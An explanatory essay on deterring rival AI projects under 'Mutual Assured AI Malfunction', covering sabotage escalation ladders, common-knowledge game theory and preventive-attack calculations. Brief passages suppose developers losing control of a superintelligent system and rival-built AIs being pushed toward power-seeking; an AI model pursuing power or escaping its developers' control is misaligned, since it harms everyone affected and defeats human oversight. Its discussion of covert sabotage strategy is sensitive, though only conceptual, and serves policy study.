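# Deterring a Rival's AI Project: What Both Sides Must Know and Believe

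## What does it mean to deter a rival's AI project?

Deterrence means persuading another party not to act by making it expect that acting will fail or do it more harm than good. Governments have long used it to prevent invasion and, since the 1940s, nuclear attack. In 2025, "Superintelligence Strategy" argued that the United States and China would come to use it against each other's most advanced AI projects. Each would threaten to sabotage, or as a last resort bomb, any project that seemed about to give the other an unbeatable lead. Each would also hold back its own most dangerous work because it expected the same treatment.

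An AI project in this sense consists of data centres filled with specialised chips, the power stations that supply them, the researchers, and the resulting trained programs, or models. A rival can in principle attack any of these, but it is harder to say whether threatening to do so would change anyone's behaviour.

### The parts of a threat

*Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis, uses the case of Taiwan to explain the standard terms of deterrence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published the essay as his view rather than its own. In this case, the United States is the deterrer, China is the deterred party, and the unwanted action is a large-scale Chinese attack on the island. The red line is the point at which the deterrer states or implies that it will respond. Washington keeps its intentions vague under a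 policy of "strategic ambiguity", but the implied red line is the start of an attack. If China crossed it, it could face American military intervention and severe economic consequences.

China will take that prospect seriously only if it believes the deterrer has both the capability and the will to respond. Capability means the forces and technology that the response would need, and will means the readiness to use them even though the response would hurt the deterrer too. Doubt about either one puts deterrence at risk. Beijing might accept that the US Navy could defeat an invasion of Taiwan but doubt that a president would risk the fleet. Or it might believe that the president fully intends to fight but think the fleet is too weak.

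Arming Taiwan makes an invasion more likely to fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial. Sanctions would leave China worse off even if the invasion succeeded, which is deterrence by punishment. Destroying a rival's AI data centre is denial, while attacking its trade or armed forces in response to an AI project is punishment. Abecassis notes that credible denial tends to be more stable and less likely to escalate. Its weakness is that it has to work, and a threat that would only delay the unwanted action may not deter a determined opponent.

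### Why a state might fear a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives two reasons to fear a rival's AI project. The rival may come to dominate everyone else, or it may lose control of what it has built. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the company Scale AI at the time.

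Rivals fear dominance if the project succeeds. Superintelligence means AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including weapons research. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) emphasize pace over any single invention: a state that alone possessed such a system could develop and field new weapons faster than others could answer them. One such weapon might be a missile defence good enough to stop a retaliatory nuclear strike. The state would then hold a decisive advantage, a lead so large that rivals can no longer resist it militarily. Promises of peaceful use would do little to reassure rivals. In Hendrycks and Khoja's example, Russia would take no comfort from American assurances. Scholars of war call this a commitment problem, because a state cannot bind itself in advance not to use power it gains later.

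Developers who mean no harm might still build a system cleverer than themselves and lose control of it. The damage would spread beyond their country's borders, so even its allies would have grounds to object, and a sincere promise of good intentions would not remove the danger.

Both fears stem from automated AI research, in which AI systems carry out AI research and development without human researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues call it "intelligence recursion", because AI systems would be designing their own successors. Human researchers who use AI tools, however heavily, do not meet the definition. In Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja (2025), *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, a podcast episode from the legal publication Lawfare, Hendrycks gives a rough example. A company with some 200 researchers, the number he gives for OpenAI, runs 100,000 copies of a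 world-class AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. On paper, the company now has the equivalent of ten million researchers, or 50,000 times its old staff. Output would hardly rise in proportion, since experiments also take chips and time, but even a small fraction of that increase would be large.

This is why a modest lead could matter. Two analysts, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, had objected that the United States and China were probably only months apart in AI, too small a gap to suggest that either was about to dominate the world. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that months could be enough if the leader automates its research within them. The size of the present gap cannot settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about how the gap would change once research is automated.

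A state may act on the fear whether or not it is well founded. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a paper from the American research institute RAND, describes an all-out race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches human reasoning across the board). In this account, states race because they expect the first one to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

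### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no great power will stand by while a rival turns an AI lead into permanent supremacy, or risks everyone's safety on a system it may fail to control. Great powers also have the means to interfere. A government that seeks AI dominance should therefore expect its rivals to disable the project before it nears completion, and that expectation gives it less reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power can still destroy the other after being struck first. Unlike MAD, which relies on retaliation for an attack, MAIM relies on stopping a project in advance.

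Deterrence depends heavily on whether a state has the means to disrupt its rival's project. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. The supply chain for the best chips is fragile. In September 2025 they judged that security at most AI companies was remarkably lax against a well-resourced state. A developer could fix these weaknesses, but only with time and effort that it would otherwise use to stay ahead.

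The possible responses form an escalation ladder, from small, hidden acts to large, open ones. At the bottom is espionage, which a state uses to learn what its rival is building. Next comes covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centres. At the top are wider hostilities, which threaten things unrelated to AI. Any attack meant to disable the project itself, from covert sabotage to a military strike, is called a maiming attack. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he thought physical strikes would be "pretty needless", because lesser measures would be enough.

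Abecassis explains that each rung of the ladder gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a milder measure suffices before trying a harsher one. He also observes that the top of the ladder is a different kind of threat from the rest. Sabotaging an AI project is denial, while hostilities against other targets are punishment and carry the added danger of a general war.

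Hendrycks and colleagues go further and say that MAIM is already the default. They mean that states can already spy on and disrupt one another's projects, so the vulnerability exists without a treaty. But Abecassis asks why, if MAIM is the default, the world has not already seen threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, beyond American limits on chip exports. And in March 2025 Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he was describing where the world might be later, and was not claiming that China thought this way yet. So at the time of the proposal, states were vulnerable to one another but did not yet share the expectation of attack needed for deterrence.

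The authors do not propose to leave the condition as they find it. An unregulated version would be dangerous, since a nervous government could strike too early or mistake a small act of sabotage for the opening of a war. As Hendrycks and Khoja restate them, the stabilising measures are these:

- Governments make the escalation ladder explicit, and tie the disruption of AI projects to concrete national security interests.
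- They hold talks to clarify red lines and to revise them as the technology changes.
- They refrain from hardening their own AI projects against sabotage in ways that a rival would read as a drastic escalation.
- They open their projects to one another through transparency and verification, including inspections of data centres.

The original proposal also has states build data centres away from cities. Hendrycks compares this to the Cold War practice of aiming missiles at military bases rather than cities. If an attacker has to cut the power to a data centre, it is better that no city shares the supply. The advice against hardening will seem the oddest to anyone used to ordinary security policy, because it asks a state to deliberately leave its most valuable technology exposed. In the Lawfare interview, Hendrycks argues that security strong enough to keep out a superpower would take many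 years, damage the developer's competitiveness and make the rivalry less stable.

### Prediction and recommendation

MAIM contains a prediction about what states will do and a recommendation about what they should do, and some of its critics have confused the two. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates them. The descriptive claim is that the United States will not develop superintelligence alone, because threats or acts of sabotage will prevent it. The normative claim is that the safest likely path is for both countries to advance slowly together under a continuing threat of sabotage, and that well-meaning people should try to bring this about. A person can accept either claim without accepting the other. Hendrycks and colleagues defend both, though they predict that states will be driven to attack and do not call for the attacks.

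Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, bases the prediction on three premises, each with a probability. China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%). If so, China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60%). If both hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%). Multiplying these gives the prediction a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. He assumes the United States leads only for simplicity, and others have considered the reverse. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, the former American official Jacob Stokes lists cyberattack, sabotage and, as the most dangerous option, missile strikes among the possible responses if China gets ahead.

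The 25% is one analyst's judgement, and modest changes to the premises alter it considerably. If each premise were given 80%, the result would be 51%. The figure also measures something slightly different from deterrence, because Delaney's middle premise requires attacks that do real damage. A threat that persuaded Washington never to race would not count towards it. Delaney does remark that the United States might choose not to race if it foresaw all this, which would be deterrence in the strict sense, but his figure doesn't estimate that outcome separately.

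Whether someone should want MAIM depends on how they rank three outcomes that Delaney compares: a nuclear war that grows out of sabotage, a long joint slowdown that the two powers negotiate, and an uninterrupted American race to superintelligence. People will rank these differently depending on how bad they think a nuclear war would be, how likely they think researchers are to solve alignment (making an AI pursue what its makers intend) with or without extra time, and how they value a future shared with China. Someone who prefers MAIM would put data centres in remote places and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, while someone who prefers the race would harden the data centres and threaten severe retaliation.

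Hendrycks and Khoja defend the recommendation by arguing that any race to superintelligence brings poor visibility, sudden breakthroughs and the temptation to strike early, and that agreed rules reduce these dangers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that the arrangement would last, because chips and algorithms are likely to keep improving. It also suggests that each side might build AI systems to favour itself and police the other, which could encourage power-seeking in those systems. The disagreement about duration is smaller than it looks, because Hendrycks and Khoja ask only for some years of restraint, until states can move to something easier to verify.

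### Seven conditions

Abecassis tests the proposal against a checklist of seven conditions that he derives from the general study of deterrence. They are listed here with what each requires in the case of AI.

1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line. There must be some identifiable stage, such as automated AI research, through which every practical route to superintelligence passes.
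2. The deterrer can monitor the red line. A foreign government has to notice what a model inside someone else's data centre has become able to do, and notice it early enough to act.
3. The deterrer can communicate the red line clearly. Both governments need the same understanding of which capability is forbidden, although AI systems improve by degrees and in many fields at once.
4. The deterrer's capability is credible. The rival must believe that sabotage would stop its project, and would not merely send its engineers back to the last saved copy of the model.
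5. The deterrer's will is credible. The rival must believe that a government would really attack AI facilities on foreign soil and accept what followed.
6. The cost that the deterrer threatens outweighs the rival's potential net gains. The expected loss has to exceed a prize that some leaders may regard as permanent security or mastery of the world.
7. The rival responds to costs and benefits. Its leaders have to weigh the consequences even when they are frightened, and have to be willing to restrain the private firms that do most of the work.

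Abecassis sees the most serious problems with the first three and would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip production or large concentrations of computing power. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can deter even without a precise line.

The sixth condition is demanding, as a simple calculation shows. Let *p* be the rival's estimate of the probability that sabotage will defeat its project, *G* what it would gain from success, and *L* what it would lose if the project were defeated, including any further punishment. If it loses nothing by holding back, a rival that weighs expected gains against expected losses will hold back when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*G*, or when *p* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the gain is nine times the loss, the rival must think sabotage more than 90% likely to succeed before it holds back. A cautious government might hold back at a lower probability,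 as Abecassis allows.

But holding back may also harm a state if the other side uses the pause to get ahead. Call that harm *D*. The threshold becomes (*G* + *D*)/(*G* + *L*), and once *D* is as large as *L* it reaches 100%, at which point no threat of sabotage can deter. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND made much the same objection in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, arguing that halting one's own programme is about as bad as having a rival wreck it. The deterrer can lower the threshold by raising *L*, through threats of punishment beyond the project, or by reducing *D*, through assurance, the promise that a state which holds back will not be attacked or overtaken. The seven conditions do not list assurance separately, but the calculation depends on it.

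The rival's leaders have to estimate every quantity in that sum. Of the seven conditions on the checklist, the first is about the technology alone, the second is about what the deterrer can find out, and the other five depend on what the deterred party understands, believes or is prepared to weigh. A state could have excellent cyber forces and still fail to deter a rival that had never heard of them or did not think the state would use them. *Against racing to AGI* concludes that MAIM works only if the key people already believe in it, and warns that there is always someone who has not heard. Mistaken beliefs can also do damage. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says the danger to stability comes when either power thinks the other is on the verge of superintelligence, and either could be mistaken about that.

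Under MAIM, each government is also both deterring and being deterred, so the checklist applies in both directions. China has to believe that the United States would attack, and the United States has to know that China believes it. Otherwise, if a year passes with little visible activity in Chinese AI, Washington cannot tell whether China fears sabotage or has a project that the United States has failed to find. Beijing, in turn, has to guess how Washington interprets the lack of activity. Game theorists studied how many levels of such beliefs are needed, and whether both sides' readiness to attack must be fully common knowledge, long before anyone applied the problem to AI.

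## What does common knowledge add to what each side already knows?

Suppose every student in a class has heard privately that the teacher will be late. Each may think nobody else knows. If one of them then says it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the teacher, but each student now knows that the others know, knows that the others know that everyone knows, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), which gives this example, calls what the students had before the remark mutual knowledge and what they had after it common knowledge.

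Common knowledge can change what people do even when each of them already knows the fact in question. In one version of an old puzzle, two diners have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not their own. The cook announces that at least one of them is messy, which both already knew, and says he will keep ringing a bell until everyone messy has wiped their face. Neither moves at the first ring, but both reach for a napkin at the second. Each has worked out that if their own face were clean, the other would have seen no sauce and wiped their face at the first ring.

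Hendrycks and colleagues write that for MAIM to deter, each side's readiness to maim "must be common knowledge", so that no state misreads a cyberattack on its AI project and escalates needlessly. On this account, common knowledge serves both to deter the project and to keep a limited attack from escalating. Elsewhere in the same chapter they seem to require less, saying that states need only "collectively recognize their strategic situation". They don't explain why mutual knowledge would not be enough, a question game theory can partly answer.

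### The definitions

The formal definition starts from a set of possible worlds, each a complete description of how things might be. A fact *A* is true in some worlds and false in others. K(*A*) is the set of worlds in which both governments know *A*. K(K(*A*)) is the set in which both know that both know it, and K(K(K(*A*))) adds another level. *A* is common knowledge in any world that belongs to every set in this endless series, so no finite number of levels is enough.

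The philosopher David Lewis showed in *Convention* (1969) that a few conditions generate all the levels at once. There must be some state of affairs, such as an announcement, that everyone knows to hold. Everyone must be able to tell from it both that everyone knows it holds and that *A* is true. They must also know that they draw the same conclusions from it. The levels then follow from the situation, so no cabinet has to think through an infinite list, which would be impossible. Lewis later regretted the word "knowledge" because what people share may be false; for example, two governments could take it as common ground that sabotage works and both be wrong.

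The economist Robert Aumann (1976) gave a definition that is easier to apply. One world is "reachable" from another if a chain of steps connects them, where each step joins two worlds that at least one party cannot tell apart. A fact is common knowledge if it is true in every world reachable from the actual one. If even one chain, however long, leads from the actual world to a world where the fact is false, the fact is not common knowledge.

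### When restraint depends on the other side

A small game shows where such beliefs start to matter. The United States and China each choose to race towards superintelligence or restrain themselves. The American payoff comes first in each cell, and the numbers are illustrative.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

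Each side likes joint restraint best. A side that races against a restrained rival gets only 3, because the rival will probably wreck its project. A side that restrains itself while its rival races gets 0, because the rival might still finish its project.

Let *q* be the probability that China restrains. Restraint is then worth 4*q* on average to the United States, and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Restraint is at least as good as racing only if *q* is 2/3 or more. China faces the same calculation about the United States. So what the United States expects China to do depends on what it thinks China expects it to do, which depends on what China thinks the United States expects, and so on.

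If the game and both sides' rationality are common knowledge, joint restraint can sustain itself because neither side gains by departing from it alone. Joint racing can sustain itself for the same reason. Common knowledge of the situation therefore makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it, and each government still needs some reason to expect restraint rather than racing.

Now suppose this game applies only if sabotaging AI projects works. If it doesn't, the payoff for racing against a restrained rival is 5, and the other payoffs stay the same. Racing is then the best choice whatever the other side does. Restraint makes sense only if each government is confident that sabotage works and confident that the other is too.

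### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that a government and its rival can send messages back and forth until both know the fact to a great many levels, and still completely fail to build that confidence. In the paper, two players must coordinate in one of two possible games, but only one of them learns which game it is. The restraint game fits this set-up with little change.

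Suppose only the United States learns whether sabotage works, and both sides initially thought there was a 50% chance that it would. If it works, an American computer automatically sends China a message. China's computer confirms receipt, the American computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small probability *e* of being lost, and the exchange stops when one is. If *e* is 1%, the computers send about a hundred messages on average before one is lost. By then each side knows that sabotage works, knows that the other knows, and so on for dozens of levels.

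But neither side will restrain, for the following reasons.

1. If sabotage does not work, the United States races, and no message goes out.
2. If China has received nothing, either sabotage does not work or the only message went missing. With *e* at 1%, China is about 99% sure that sabotage does not work. It races.
3. Suppose the United States has sent one message and has no reply. Its own message may have gone missing, which had probability *e*. Or the message arrived and China's confirmation went missing, which had probability (1 − *e*)*e*. Dividing *e* by the sum of the two gives 1/(2 − *e*), just over one half, as the probability that China never heard. In that case China races. The probability that China restrains is therefore below one half, well short of the 2/3 that the United States needs. So it races, although it knows for certain that sabotage works.
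4. Suppose China has received one message, confirmed it and heard nothing more. By the same arithmetic, it puts just over one half on its confirmation having gone missing. If so, the United States is in the position described in step 3 and races. China therefore races too.
5. The argument repeats for two messages, three messages and any finite number.

Under Aumann's definition, a fact is common knowledge only if it holds in every world that can be reached through a chain of worlds, each of which one side cannot tell apart from the next. A government that has sent a message and heard nothing cannot tell whether its message or the reply was lost. Such pairs of worlds link an exchange of a hundred messages to the world in which sabotage fails and nobody sent anything, so no number of messages makes it common knowledge that sabotage would work.

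The result depends on several conditions, and each could fail in practice.

- There must be some chance that racing is simply best. It need not be large. With these payoffs and *e* at 1%, the unravelling starts if both sides initially see a chance of more than about 0.5% that sabotage does not work.
- Restraint has to be the riskier choice, in the sense that a government needs at least even odds of the other's restraint before it will join. If restraining alone paid 1.5 rather than 0, the required confidence would fall from 2/3 to 1/3, and both sides could restrain after one message.
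- One side must learn the fact first and pass it on. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator who informs both players in the same way, and finds that they can coordinate if messages rarely fail. With the payoffs used here, and messages that fail independently, "rarely" means no more than one time in three.
- Both governments must be perfectly rational, and this must itself be common knowledge.

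The result does not depend on some features of the story that seem artificial. *Faulty Communication* (Morris 2000) shows that it still holds when the timing of messages is more realistic, and when there are more than two players who meet in public but never all at once. It may also hold when players choose whether to communicate.

The condition about rationality looks to me like the least accurate description of governments, and the philosopher Harvey Lederman has attacked the result on those grounds. He argues that common knowledge of rationality is a simplification that makes models tractable and is generally false outside them. If one player thinks the other is likely enough to cooperate against its own calculated interest, the two can coordinate after a few messages. In the restraint game, suppose China has received one message and believes there is slightly more than a one-in-three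 chance that the American president will restrain whenever sabotage works, no matter what else happens. China can then restrain, and so can a United States that acts only on its calculated interest, once it has a confirmation.

Rubinstein thought the result clashed with what people would do after, say, 17 messages. Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson offered another way to resolve this conflict in 2001. If sending messages or attending to them takes effort, long exchanges either never happen or go unread. Morris (2002), in *Coordination, Communication, and Common Knowledge*, defends the puzzle as useful for understanding how people really coordinate under uncertainty. The electronic mail game would be a poor forecast of US–China relations, but it does show that counting levels of knowledge is the wrong way to measure how well two governments understand each other.

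### Common belief and public events

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, proposed a better measure than a shortened list of levels. It keeps every level but doesn't require certainty. A fact is common *p*-belief if each side believes it with probability at least *p*, believes with probability at least *p* that both sides do so, and so on without end. Here *p* is a degree of confidence, not the chance that sabotage succeeds. If *p* is high enough, players can coordinate nearly as well as with common knowledge. In the restraint game, a government that has received a message already knows that sabotage works, so a *p* of 2/3 is enough.

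In the electronic mail game, confirmations make it harder for the two sides to coordinate. Suppose the United States sends one message and China can't reply. If the message arrives, China knows that sabotage works, the United States is 99% sure that China knows, and China knows that the United States is this sure. Every further level of belief also stands at 99% or better, so the two sides have common 99% belief. Both can then show restraint, though 1% of the time the message is lost and the United States restrains itself alone. When confirmations are turned on, a sender who gets no reply puts the chance that its last message arrived at just under even. That doubt carries over to every later level of belief, so even a hundred messages don't create the common 99% belief that a single message creates without confirmations.

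Even with the confirmations on, a plan for mutual restraint can leave a government with little to gain by breaking it, according to a result by Monderer and Samet that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Suppose the United States plans to restrain whenever sabotage works, and China plans to restrain once it has received any message. The United States would do better by racing only if its first message gets no reply, which happens about 2% of the time when sabotage works. Racing would then be worth about half a point more than restraint. Averaged over all the cases in which sabotage works, the gain from switching to racing after that silence is about a hundredth of a point. A government that could commit itself in advance would therefore give up almost nothing by keeping to the plan. But a government that reconsidered whenever it got no reply would break the plan, and its rival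 would have to allow for that.

Public events produce common belief because each side's beliefs about what the other believes come from the same event. When both governments watch the same announcement, each sees it and sees the other seeing it, so they don't need separate messages to confirm each level of belief. If everyone is at least 95% sure of an event whenever it happens, then everyone is also at least 95% sure that everyone else is that sure. The same holds at every further level, so doubt doesn't accumulate. Under Lewis's conditions, this can fail if one party misses the event, suspects that the other missed it, or doubts that the other drew the obvious conclusion. An American speech about sabotage would fail in the last way if Beijing thought it was meant for American voters.

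People can gain common knowledge without a public event. Michael Chwe studied groups in which each person will join a revolt only if enough others do, and knows only the thresholds of their own contacts. Suppose four people each require at least three participants, counting themselves. If they stand in a square and each is in touch with only two neighbours, nobody revolts, although each knows of three willing people, including themselves. This is because nobody can be sure what their neighbours know about the person at the opposite corner. If three of them are instead in direct contact with one another, those three revolt, because each knows what the other two know. Their thresholds are then common knowledge among them, provided they also have common knowledge of who talks to whom.

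Lederman doubts that even public events produce common knowledge in the strict sense. Suppose Alice and Bob both look at a toy boat with a mast 300 cm tall. Both find it obvious that the mast is taller than 100 cm. But because eyesight is approximate, for all Alice knows, the mast looks 299 cm tall to Bob, and if it did, then for all Bob would know, it looks 298 cm tall to Alice. The steps continue down to 100 cm, so by Aumann's test the two lack common knowledge of something obvious. Immerman (2021) replies that the chain breaks if people know that some heights are ruled out, as they would if they knew somebody had stolen every mast between 100 and 300 cm. If that is right, two governments will find it easier to reach common knowledge of a discrete act, such as an explosion at a data centre, than of an AI capability that improves by small degrees. Lederman, however, thinks people coordinate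 perfectly well without common knowledge.

### Reciprocal fear

Beliefs about beliefs can also increase the risk of attack. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined the idea that a small initial chance of attack grows through a "multiplier" effect, as each side fears that the other will attack out of fear. He asked whether this could happen to two rational players who fully understood their situation, and tried to build an explicit model in which it did.

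In a simple model, each side has a 5% chance of attacking for reasons of its own, and fear adds 0.8 of a percentage point for every point of risk it sees in the other. A government that sees a 5% risk becomes 9% likely to attack. Its rival notices and becomes 12.2% likely to attack, and the process continues until both sides settle at 25%, five times the risk if each had calmly accepted the other's 5%. If fear added a full point for every point of perceived risk, the risk would keep rising until an attack was certain.

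Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) applies the idea to AI. A government reasons that if its rival thinks it is close to superintelligence, the rival will attack and win the contest. It concludes that it must attack first, especially if it suspects that the rival is close too. Each side understands this reasoning and knows that the other does, which adds to the pressure to strike. A government might therefore strike even if it knows its own project is years from success, because it thinks the rival believes otherwise.

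Striking first, however, helps only if it stops the rival from attacking, and wrecking a data centre leaves the rival's hackers and missiles intact. If each side can still disable the other's project after losing its own, a government loses little by waiting. Striking first would help in two situations. The strike might also destroy the forces that would retaliate, but that would already be war. Or AI progress might be so fast that a state whose project has been disabled has no time to retaliate before its rival finishes. Arnold has the second case in mind when he points to a "fast takeoff", in which AI moves from roughly human ability to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days. The spiral is therefore a serious danger if the last stage is that fast, but much less of one if it takes a year.

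### Which beliefs each requirement needs

The claim that readiness to maim must be common knowledge combines several requirements that differ in who has to believe what.

| Requirement | Belief needed | Beliefs about beliefs? |
|---|---|---|
| The threat deters a project | The rival believes that the deterrer can and will attack | No |
| The rival knows the red line | The rival believes that a certain step will bring an attack | No |
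| The rival does not expect to cross the line in secret | The rival believes that the deterrer will come to know | Yes, one level |
| The deterrer can tell defiance from misunderstanding | The deterrer believes that the rival knew where the line was | Yes, one level |
| Both sides restrain when restraining alone is costly | Each believes that the other will restrain, and that the other expects the same of it | Yes, at every level, though not with certainty |
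| A limited attack stays limited | The victim believes that the attacker will stop, and the attacker expects the victim to believe it | Yes, at least one level |

Plain deterrence needs the least shared knowledge. A threat kept secret deters nobody, and a bluff deters if the rival believes it. Suppose Beijing shelves a bid for superintelligence because it is convinced that the United States would sabotage it. That decision doesn't depend on whether Washington knows that Beijing is convinced. Washington's ignorance may do damage later, since a government that doesn't realise its threat is working may attack needlessly or issue a more alarming threat. But the deterrence itself required only Beijing's belief, so Hendrycks and colleagues ask for more than they need on this point.

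Their case is stronger for mutual restraint, although the need for shared belief depends on how well sabotage works. In the game above, a state that restrains alone gets 0. But that state can still sabotage its rival's project, and the better it can do so, the less it suffers by restraining alone. If its payoff is then *x*, the confidence it needs in the other's restraint becomes (2 − *x*)/(3 − *x*), which is 2/3 when *x* is 0, one half when *x* is 1, and zero when *x* reaches 2. Above 2, restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does, so neither state needs beliefs about the other's beliefs. If sabotage is as easy as Hendrycks and colleagues say, restraint hardly needs common knowledge. Common knowledge matters most when sabotage is unreliable, which also makes the threat of sabotage weaker.

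The best case for common knowledge is an attack that could be misread. If the cooling fails at a large Chinese data centre and engineers trace the fault to American hackers, Beijing has to decide whether this is the whole attack or the start of a war. If it believes Washington will stop there, it can respond in proportion. But Washington also has to expect Beijing to believe this. If Washington thinks Beijing will assume a war is starting, it may put its forces on alert before the sabotage begins, and Beijing will see the alert and assume exactly that. Each side's caution depends on how it expects the other to interpret events, and a shared understanding can solve this problem.

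If it is common knowledge only that a state is ready to sabotage its rival's AI project, the victim of an attack can recognise such sabotage as one possible explanation but can't rule out worse ones. A state that is ready to cut the power to a data centre may also be ready to cut it to an air base. The victim therefore also needs to know the point beyond which the attacker will not go. Hendrycks and colleagues partly recognise this when they ask states to clarify the escalation ladder.

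But they also advise states to expand their arsenal of cyberattacks on AI projects, and note with approval that some of these are hard to detect because training runs are unpredictable enough to hide the interference. A hidden attack avoids a public confrontation, but it also leads states to suspect sabotage whenever a training run goes badly. If governments openly declared that they were prepared to sabotage AI projects but kept each operation secret, they would have common knowledge of the policy and very little shared knowledge of whether anyone was carrying it out.

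Common knowledge of readiness also worsens Arnold's spiral. If each government knows that the other is ready to attack, and knows that the other knows the same of it, each has reason to fear a strike based on a mistaken view of its progress. Assurance that an attack will come only if a project crosses the red line reduces that fear. A state can make its readiness public by building weapons and talking about them, but it can't use weapons to show that it will leave a restrained rival alone.

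## When does a state see a rival's AI programme as a threat?

A government that is ready to sabotage a rival's AI project must decide when the project is dangerous enough to attack. The rival has no reason to hold back if no project could ever seem that dangerous, and holding back will not protect it if almost any project would.

Scholars of war call an attack preventive when a state launches it to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and pre-emptive when the state thinks the rival is about to attack. The attacks that Hendrycks and colleagues predict are preventive, because they would hit a project that has not yet harmed anyone.

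### Why a shift in power can lead to war

Wars are expensive, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is the commitment problem, which a made-up example can illustrate.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 points a year for ten years, and a war would settle who gets it for good. The established state has a 60% chance of winning a war today, and each side would lose 50 points by fighting. The established state can therefore expect 0.6 × 1,000 − 50, or 550 points, from war, and the rising state can expect 350. If the rising state instead let the established state have 60 points a year, the established state would get 600 in total and the rising state would keep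 400, so both prefer the bargain.

But suppose the established state's chance of winning will drop to 30% after a year. The rising state could then push its rival's share down to about 30 points a year. Even if the rising state gives up everything in the first year, the established state gets only 100 + 9 × 30, or 370 points. It would get 550 from war now, so it fights. The rising state would gladly promise to keep handing over 60 points a year, but nobody could hold it to that promise once it was stronger.

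The risk of war depends heavily on the size of the shift in power. If the established state's chance of winning fell only from 60% to 58%, concessions in the first year could still prevent war, however hard a bargain the rising state drove afterwards. Robert Powell generalised this in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), arguing that bargaining breaks down when power shifts too far and too fast for concessions to compensate.

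Superintelligence, as Hendrycks and colleagues describe it, would shift power as much and as quickly as anyone has imagined. *Against racing to AGI* lists preventive war among five catastrophic risks of a race, and calls it especially plausible if the leading state will not or cannot credibly promise not to dominate others. In the example, though, both states knew that the shift was coming and that a war would settle the matter, while a government looking at a rival's data centres would know neither of these things.

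### A rule for when to attack

A simple rule takes this uncertainty into account. It has four terms, and the letters have new meanings here:

- *q* is the probability that the rival's project will give it a decisive advantage if nobody interferes.
- *L* is what the threatened state would lose if that happened.
- *s* is the probability that an attack would prevent it.
- *c* is the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation and the risk of a wider war.

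If the state does nothing, its expected loss is *qL*. If it attacks, it pays *c* for certain. It also suffers the loss if the project would have succeeded and the attack fails to stop it, which adds *q*(1 − *s*)*L*. Attacking is the better choice when *c* + *q*(1 − *s*)*L* is less than *qL*, which simplifies to:

*s* × *q* × *L* > *c*

Suppose the state loses 100 if the rival succeeds and 15 by attacking, and an attack has an even chance of working. The state then attacks if 50*q* is greater than 15, which means it thinks the rival's chance of success, *q*, is above 30%. It may therefore attack even if it thinks the rival will probably fail. The numbers are illustrative, but they show how much each belief matters.

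| What the government believes | Changed term | Tipping point for *q* |
|---|---|---|
| The starting case | None | 0.30 |
| The rival's advantage would do half as much harm | *L* = 50 | 0.60 |
| It would do twice as much harm | *L* = 200 | 0.15 |
| An attack is half as likely to work | *s* = 0.25 | 0.60 |
| The rival could not trace the attack | *c* = 5 | 0.10 |
| The rival would retaliate heavily | *c* = 40 | 0.80 |
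| The attack would probably start a major war | *c* = 60 | None: even certainty is not enough |

Each rung of the escalation ladder also has its own tipping point. Suppose covert sabotage has a 10% chance of stopping the project and a downside of 1 point for the attacker, while a missile strike has an 80% chance and a downside of 40. Sabotage becomes worthwhile at *q* = 0.1 and a strike at 0.5, but a strike becomes better than sabotage only at about 0.56. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, makes a related point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. If an attack has little downside, even a minuscule chance of success may be enough to tempt an attacker, and some attacks on AI projects would have very little downside.

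Mueller sorts the ways of averting a preventive attack into three groups, each affecting a different part of the rule. Protecting a project lowers *s*, threatening retaliation raises *c*, and reassuring the rival lowers the loss it expects. MAIM advises against hardening, deliberately giving up much of the protection. This keeps *s* high and the tipping point low, which makes the threat of attack more believable but also makes an attack on a harmless project more likely.

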